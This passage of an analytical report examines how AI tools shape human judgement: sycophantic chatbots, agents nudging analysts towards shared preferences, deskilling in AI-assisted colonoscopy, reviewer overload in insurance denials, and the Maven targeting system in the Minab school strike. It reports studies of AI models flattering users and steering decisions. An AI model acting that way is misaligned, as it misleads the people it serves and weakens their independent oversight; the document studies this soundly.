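These experiments compare a chatbot that affirms the user with one that doesn't, so they can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. They also concern quarrels between people who know each other. A doctor or judge has less of their self-image at stake in a case, and professional habits may partly protect them.

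*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found no clear effect of sycophancy on confidence. Participants discussed topics with an AI that was objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.298). Discussing a topic, or just spending time on it, may make people more confident however the AI behaves. The conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, and longer ones might have revealed a difference.

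Participants also rated the objective version as less respectful than the other three. This may discourage developers from using it, since they have a commercial reason to build chatbots that people like.

### False agreement

People often treat agreement among experts as evidence. Suppose a health ministry asks ten specialists whether to fund a new screening programme, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If each specialist decides independently and is equally likely to say yes or no, at least nine will agree only about 2% of the time. A minister who sees nine of them agree would reasonably conclude that the evidence favours their answer.

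Now suppose all ten consult the same AI model, which always leans towards yes, and each follows it 86% of the time. At least nine of them will then say yes about 58% of the time. The minister sees the same near-unanimity, but most of it comes from a preference that the ten specialists share through the model. (The 86% comes from an agent with instructions to argue its side, so the real figure may well be lower.)

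The minister would have learned from disagreement that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Independent analysts often disagree. gentic.news describes a study in which human researchers reached inconsistent findings from the same starting point, and a later exercise in which AI analyses of the same problem converged on a narrow range of reasonable interpretations. Readers who saw only the AI analyses would think the answer was more certain than it is.

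IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a "false consensus" and worry that it could make AI safety reviews less independent. How soon this could happen depends on how widely people use the same tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Social scientists also don't all use the same model, although different models may share some preferences.

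Consistency can be a virtue, particularly in government. Two defendants with the same record and charge should not be treated differently because they came before different judges, and a shared tool could reduce this unfairness. But a legislature or sentencing commission can also make decisions consistent, and it has to state the rule publicly and answer for it. If the consistency comes from a model's default preference, nobody has to defend that preference, and officials may not know it exists.

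### Two proposed remedies

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that AI agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the strongest case for each option. They did not test either remedy, but their results give some idea of how well the first might work.

Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 points. Across all the choices, the agent's preference shifted decisions by 72 points. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, so having a view first seems to reduce the agent's influence, though most of it remains. The reduction may be smaller when the software asks analysts for their view, because the 53-point figure comes from 38 cases in which they volunteered one, and people who give an opinion only because they were asked may hold it less firmly.

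Users who tell a chatbot their view make it easier for the chatbot to be sycophantic and agree with them. A doctor who types "I'm leaning towards surgery" may get a stronger argument for surgery than if she had asked a neutral question. She could avoid this by writing her view down without showing it to the AI.

Presenting both sides deals more directly with the problem in the trial, where the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so an agent would have had to make the other case unprompted to reach them. But the agent would still choose which two options to present, and it could unintentionally argue one better than the other. Busy people may also read only the first argument. Where the evidence clearly favours one option, making a strong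 case for both would mislead people.

Researchers could test both remedies by repeating the coin-flip trial and randomising how the agent presents its advice. A remedy works if people's choices no longer depend on which option the agent favours. The test should also measure serious errors and time taken, because a format that protects people's independence could reduce the agent's apparent benefits.

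For some decisions, a better approach is to show how much the judgement calls matter. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to know how its conclusions would change under alternative choices. The cooperative's four choices can combine in 16 ways, and a coding agent could run them all in what statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If the service met the board's threshold in 15 of them, the choices would hardly matter. If it met the threshold in only eight, the board would know it had to decide what it meant by productivity. This approach doesn't depend on analysts noticing the agent's influence on them, but it does require being able to rerun the decision. A doctor can't try both surgery and monitoring on the same patient to see which turns out better.

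## Loss of skill through regular use

An AI tool can also affect the decisions people make without it. A doctor who has worked with detection software every day for a year may do worse than she used to when the software breaks down. People use the word deskilling for at least four different problems:

- Deskilling in the strict sense is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of unaided practice.
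- Never-skilling happens when a trainee doesn't acquire the skill in the first place, because software did that part of the work from the start.
- A temporary dip is a fall in performance just after someone loses the tool. They have got used to its prompts, but they soon recover.
- Inherited error means that a person has learned the tool's mistakes and repeats them when working alone.

A person who performs poorly without the tool may have lost a skill, picked up an error from the tool, or hit a temporary dip. Practice should restore a lost skill, but practice without feedback could entrench an error, and a temporary dip may pass with time. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible harm of this kind, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. However, the loss is visible only if someone tests the person without the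 tool.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything suspicious in the video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

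*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

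| Examinations without AI | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

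In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI, about three points higher than without it. Both rates were below what the same doctors had achieved before the software arrived, so comparing only these two would overstate AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because regular use may have made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this would depend on whether the doctors in those groups had used AI.

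### What else changed in Poland

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, unless researchers measure those changes and adjust for them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of this study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of diagnostic examinations, including those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

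In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Those figures may overstate the rise in their total workload, because the extra examinations replaced screening ones. But the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't rule out that they hurried.

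The patients also changed, though the differences that Budzyń and colleagues measured don't explain the fall. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the median age was slightly lower, at 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so age alone could cause a six-point fall only if the share of older patients dropped by about 29 points. The medians suggest a much smaller shift. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of patients were examined, and the reason for an examination also affects how likely an adenoma is.

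The low detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Detection software usually raises the rate, but the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Skill loss would explain this if the software made up for only part of it, but so would a change in patients or workload that lowered detection both with and without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. The number of adenomas per examination gives this objection little support. It fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop probably missed statistical significance because counts vary so much between patients. The steady number of advanced adenomas supports the objection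 better, since these are the growths most likely to become cancer. But doctors found only about 90 of them across both periods, too few to show a moderate decline.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The highest starting rate at any centre, 39.7%, fell by 12 points.

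Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. If so, the fall would be temporary. This explanation fits a laboratory finding that endoscopists move their eyes less across the screen when detection software is on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software's mark may keep waiting when it is off.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of a task when software takes over one part. An endoscopist might search less for growths and take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. The study didn't measure whether other parts of the doctors'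 work improved. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues pointed to airline pilots whose manual skills had declined with heavy automation, but described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved and stayed at a higher level, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

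Three years is long enough for real skill loss to appear, but doctors could also have improved for other reasons in that time. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't show whether the doctors who used it would have improved even more without it.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew the more worrying conclusion from the same data that the software might be distracting doctors with tiny growths while they missed dangerous ones. Doctors had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the group examined without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small, with 16 invasive cancers found with AI and 31 without. They added that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for software to make much difference, so the patient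 groups had probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

The same reply lists 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without, a small difference for groups of equal size. It also gives these counts as 3.0% and 4.6%, which don't fit groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages may be shares of all the growths found. If so, finding more small growths with AI would lower the percentage even if doctors missed nothing. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss because the raw counts differ nearly twofold.

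This dispute casts doubt on the adenoma detection rate, the measure that both studies used. If software mainly helps doctors find growths that would rarely become cancer, the rate can rise or fall with little effect on the number of cancers prevented. The dispute doesn't bear directly on deskilling, because it concerns what doctors miss while the software is on.

A Norwegian trial tested doctors after they had stopped using AI software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

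| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who did the examinations. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

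Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians had never relied on the software, since it hadn't raised their detection rate.

### The American trial of detection devices

In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) randomised whole facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration instead of individual patients. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received detection devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities.

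The control facilities didn't have the devices, so regular use is unlikely to have weakened their doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation of earlier trials therefore doesn't easily account for the gain of about five points. The gain also suggests that any skill loss during the trial was smaller than the benefit of the software. But the researchers didn't test doctors with the devices switched off, and they say the effect on skill hasn't been determined.

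A quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about relying on the software too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided, based on the study's results, to buy devices for all its facilities. That may well benefit patients, but it will leave the network with few doctors who have never used the software and could serve as a comparison.

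Evidence from outside medicine is scarcer. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment in which a judge saw an algorithm's advice for some defendants but not others. The researchers found no sign that seeing the advice affected the judge's later decisions, but warned that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though mostly for short tasks that matter little to the participants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip a problem and faced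 no penalty for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule therefore removed weaker participants from the group without AI but kept them in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people with an unaided pretest, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

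These participants didn't necessarily lose a skill. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while most of the AI group had asked for answers. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the type of help may not have caused the difference. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the results could also reflect a temporary dip in performance.

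Missed practice matters most for people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with access to AI understood code less well and were worse at finding faults in it. This is evidence of never-skilling, since the novices were not yet proficient. Never-skilling is not inevitable, though. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did no worse after a period with AI than before it, perhaps because they still had to operate the camera and examine the bowel themselves.

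In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A supposed AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had a particular mix of colours. In one experiment, people with the advice misjudged 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In another, people kept making the same errors after the advice stopped.

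Warnings help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people adopted fewer of the AI's errors when they learned that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. These experiments used a fictional disease, and the participants in the first were students, so experienced doctors may be harder to mislead.

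### Why skill matters even if the AI is always available

Skill loss can be harmful in a hospital even while the software keeps working, because staff who can't do a task can't check whether the software has done it properly, and can't take over in an emergency. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one adenoma, and software finds 900 of the adenomas. An endoscopist who finds 70% on her own would catch 70 of the 100 that the software misses, if her misses are unrelated to the software's. If her unaided detection rate falls to 50%, she would catch only 50, and the number of missed adenomas would rise from 30 to 50. The combined detection rate would fall only from 97% to 95%, which a hospital could easily overlook.

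The same loss of skill would matter less with better software. If the software found 990 of the adenomas, the number missed would rise only from three to five. People can also safely lose some skills because they no longer need them to notice or correct a failure. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators, and most people who have forgotten long division can still tell when a shopping bill is ten times too high. An endoscopist has no similar check for an adenoma that she and the software have both missed.

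### Unaided practice and regular testing

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods when doctors work or do simulations without AI, and separately track doctors' performance with and without it. They cite no trial of either measure. Sánchez proposes testing people's competence without AI, but says such tests still need validation.

The Polish and Japanese studies offer some indirect evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. In both, doctors performed about half of the examinations without AI after the software was introduced. Performance fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish decline was real, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it, perhaps because a colonoscopy gives doctors no feedback about what they missed.

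Unaided practice on real patients also puts some of them at risk. If the software helps as much as it did in the American trial, about five in every 100 patients examined without it will go home with an adenoma that their doctor would have found with it. Practice on recorded examinations avoids this risk, and so does asking radiologists to write down their own readings before they see the software's.

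Testing has to be separate from everyday results, because performance with a tool is a poor guide to performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had used AI later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Their speed while using AI overstated how well they would do without it. (People decided for themselves whether to use the AI, so the gap between the groups may not be its doing.)

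Skill loss would also take a long time to detect from an individual doctor's detection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 of the doctor's unaided examinations from before the change and 800 from after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 76 across both periods. Testing doctors on recorded cases should reveal a loss sooner, because examiners can choose cases that contain a known growth.

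The closest thing to a tested remedy comes from education. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some were shown how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer, and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. The experiment also tested a reward scheme that gave ten points for a correct answer with little or no help and one point after a request for the full solution, but it made no detectable difference.

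Those participants were practising a basic skill, so the result is more relevant to learners who never develop a skill than to experts who lose one. But a hospital could try the same approach with its radiologists by showing them how often they view the software's marks before finishing their own search, then testing them on scans without the software.

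## Speed, volume and unclear responsibility

The problems described so far come from how one person handles an AI's advice. But an organisation can weaken review even when each reviewer is careful, by sending reviewers more cases than they have time to check or leaving it unclear who should check what.

### The time each case gets

A simple formula gives the time reviewers can spend on a case:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes available ÷ cases

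Suppose an office has twenty reviewers on duty round the clock. A day has 1,440 minutes, so between them they have 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 cases. If software raises the number of cases to 10,000 a day, they have less than three minutes for each. (Keeping twenty people on duty at all hours takes about sixty people working eight-hour shifts. An office that employs only twenty has a third as much time per case.)

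When reviewers run out of time, the number of undetected errors can grow much faster than the number of cases. Suppose 2% of cases contain an error, and a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. Errors then remain in about 0.4% of the cases that reviewers have time to check, and in 2% of the cases that go through unchecked.

| | 1,000 cases a day | 10,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
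| Cases that get a proper check | 1,000 | 2,880 |
| Errors in all cases | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 16 | 46 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 154 |

With ten times as many cases, about 38 times as many errors get through, even though the reviewers are just as careful and the error rate is the same. The error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05% to bring the number of errors that get through back down to four.

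The extra cases may still be worth handling, for example if they are scans of women who would not otherwise have been screened. Software can also make checking faster. If it gathers the documents a reviewer needs and cuts a proper check from ten minutes to two and a half, the same twenty people can check all 10,000 cases. The Swedish MASAI trial showed that radiologists can do less reading without finding fewer cancers.

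### Insurance claims denied in about a second

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of the large American health insurer. A Cigna program called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When it wasn't, a company doctor could reject the claim in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

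At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. PxDx was formally a decision aid because a doctor signed every denial. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so in practice the matching rule made the decision.

Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it covers a limited set of low-cost services, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it runs after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill. The timing shows that the doctors were in no position to notice incorrect denials, but not how many there were, since a mismatch between diagnosis and test can be a good reason to refuse payment.

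Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 180.

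The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, still used. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating the school from the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*. The school had blue and pink walls, a sports field painted on the asphalt and an online presence going back years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

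According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. It is unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

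Some people may have known that the records were unreliable. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. They said that officials bypassed the warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike.

### What the Maven Smart System does

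The American campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. The program can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose weapons. Work that once took hours or days can take minutes.

Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

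*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. At the first day's rate, twenty reviewers working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target. The real number of reviewers isn't public, but it may not have been large. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

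The formula also leaves out work done in advance. Albergotti's sources thought that the Minab compound probably came from a list that Centcom had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Preparing targets early reduces the pressure on the first day of a war, but a site can change after lawyers check it, and in Minab a base building had become a school.

### What the UN found, what sources said and what officials confirmed

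In findings published in September 2026, the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission believed the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but did not sufficiently verify it. The mission called the failure to update and confirm the intelligence reckless, which is worse than negligent, because it concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

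"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it. The mission criticized the lack of verification, and that criticism would apply whether or not software had put the school on the list. The reported intelligence about a commander is also a reason to doubt that an old label alone caused the strike, though both could have played a part.

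Most of what is known about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account:

- Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day.
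- Some Centcom staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
- No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

Erfan (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's details in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the newsletter is openly partisan and the headline goes further than the evidence. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

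Policy as well as speed helps explain why nobody whose job was to look for civilians examined the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. A specialist looking for civilians might well have found a school with a sports field painted outside.

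Officials have confirmed much less on the record. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets in the campaign. Centcom declined to comment on AI's role in the school strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The government has not formally accepted responsibility.

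By 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry or announced a publication date. Cooper had told Congress in May that the inquiry was nearly finished. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Albergotti's sources blamed old data and human analysts, who had missed visible changes in satellite images and failed to add public information about the school to the database. If its database entry had been correct, the school would have been taken off the list. On this view, AI might have prevented the strike, since software could have compared old images with new ones or found the school through an internet search. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

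History supports part of this argument. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map, so old data can evidently cause such a mistake without Maven. People also reviewed the Minab building several times before the war without removing its military label, so a slower process might have missed the school too.

But Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's sources described staff who trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Their account is consistent with the claim that the data were wrong, and it suggests two ways the software could have made bad data more dangerous. Staff who expect a program to flag old intelligence have less reason to look for it themselves. And, as Just Security's analysis warns, a recommendation can make an old database entry look like a new finding.

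To know whether Maven made the strike more likely, investigators would have to estimate how the same campaign would have gone if staff had planned it by hand. It might have hit fewer targets on the first day, and staff might have checked each one more closely, or they might have copied the same label into the same list. The unpublished inquiry may contain evidence on this, such as how long anyone spent on the Minab entry and what they looked at. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that outdated records put the school at risk and that several checks that could have saved it failed or did not take place, but how much Maven added to the risk is unknown.

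David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. If he is right, requiring a person to approve each strike would not have saved the school, because the person who approved this one had the wrong information.

Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These could help a great deal with errors like the one in Minab, where the correct information was easy to find, but they could also give staff another reason to assume the software has done the checking. Staff also need time to follow up the warnings. If the new functions flag 5% of 1,000 targets in a day and each warning takes an hour to resolve, that adds 50 hours of work that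 day.

### Maven in Somalia

The American military introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017, long before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm there increased afterwards and finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced it.

This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the Polish colonoscopy study, because other things changed too. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. Both could have increased civilian deaths without any new software. The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest.

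Counting deaths per strike would remove part of the problem. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians and a later 40 strikes kill 20, deaths have doubled but each strike is no more dangerous. But the per-strike rate could hide an effect of the software. If Maven helped commanders find more targets, some of the extra strikes, and the resulting deaths, would be due to the software. The Somali evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer, but doesn't show that it made them more dangerous.

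Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows how detection software can create decisions. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to decide quickly whether it was a threat. The commander would not have faced that decision if the software had missed the vehicle too.

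### The disputed accounts of Lavender

The best-known claims about rushed review in war concern an Israeli system called Lavender. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man.

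According to the officers, the army had approved the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers who listened for a man's voice could catch an error only if the person was a woman. A civilian man with the same name as a militant would pass however long they listened, so more time would have helped only if officers had used it to look for other evidence.

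The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers described what people did, while the military mostly described what its rules require. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one would help settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

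Training may make soldiers harder to mislead, as the West Point experiment tentatively suggested, but even trained soldiers can't establish who someone is in 20 seconds.

### Assuming someone else has checked

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment, in which students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

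Reviewing a file is very different from hearing someone in distress, but the same thing could happen when an organisation adds reviewers for safety. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors. Two such reviewers, if their misses are unrelated, will together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses half of the errors, together they will miss 25%, more than one careful reviewer would. The second reviewer helps only if each misses less than about 45%. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

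Software can play the part of the other reviewer. In the Minab case, as Bloomberg's sources and Just Security describe it, almost everyone could point to someone or something else:

| Who or what | Reason to think the check lay elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Centcom staff | Some expected Maven to flag old intelligence |
| Palantir | It said that it was not responsible for the data |
| Military lawyers | They assess whether a target is lawful, relying on how the intelligence agency has classified it |
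| Defense Intelligence Agency | It supports the process, but Centcom must verify targets before a strike |

A lawyer could review the Minab file conscientiously and still approve it, because the file listed the building as military. Adding a second lawyer with the same file would not help, since both would start from the same wrong label. A reviewer who had to find a recent image of the site might have seen the playground.

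An organisation can reduce confusion about who is responsible by assigning each check to a named person, who must record the evidence they looked at. Managers could also use these records to see whether people had enough time. This only works if the workload is feasible. Someone made responsible for checking in a day that 1,000 target files are up to date would be blamed for errors they had no time to find.

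### Blaming the nearest person

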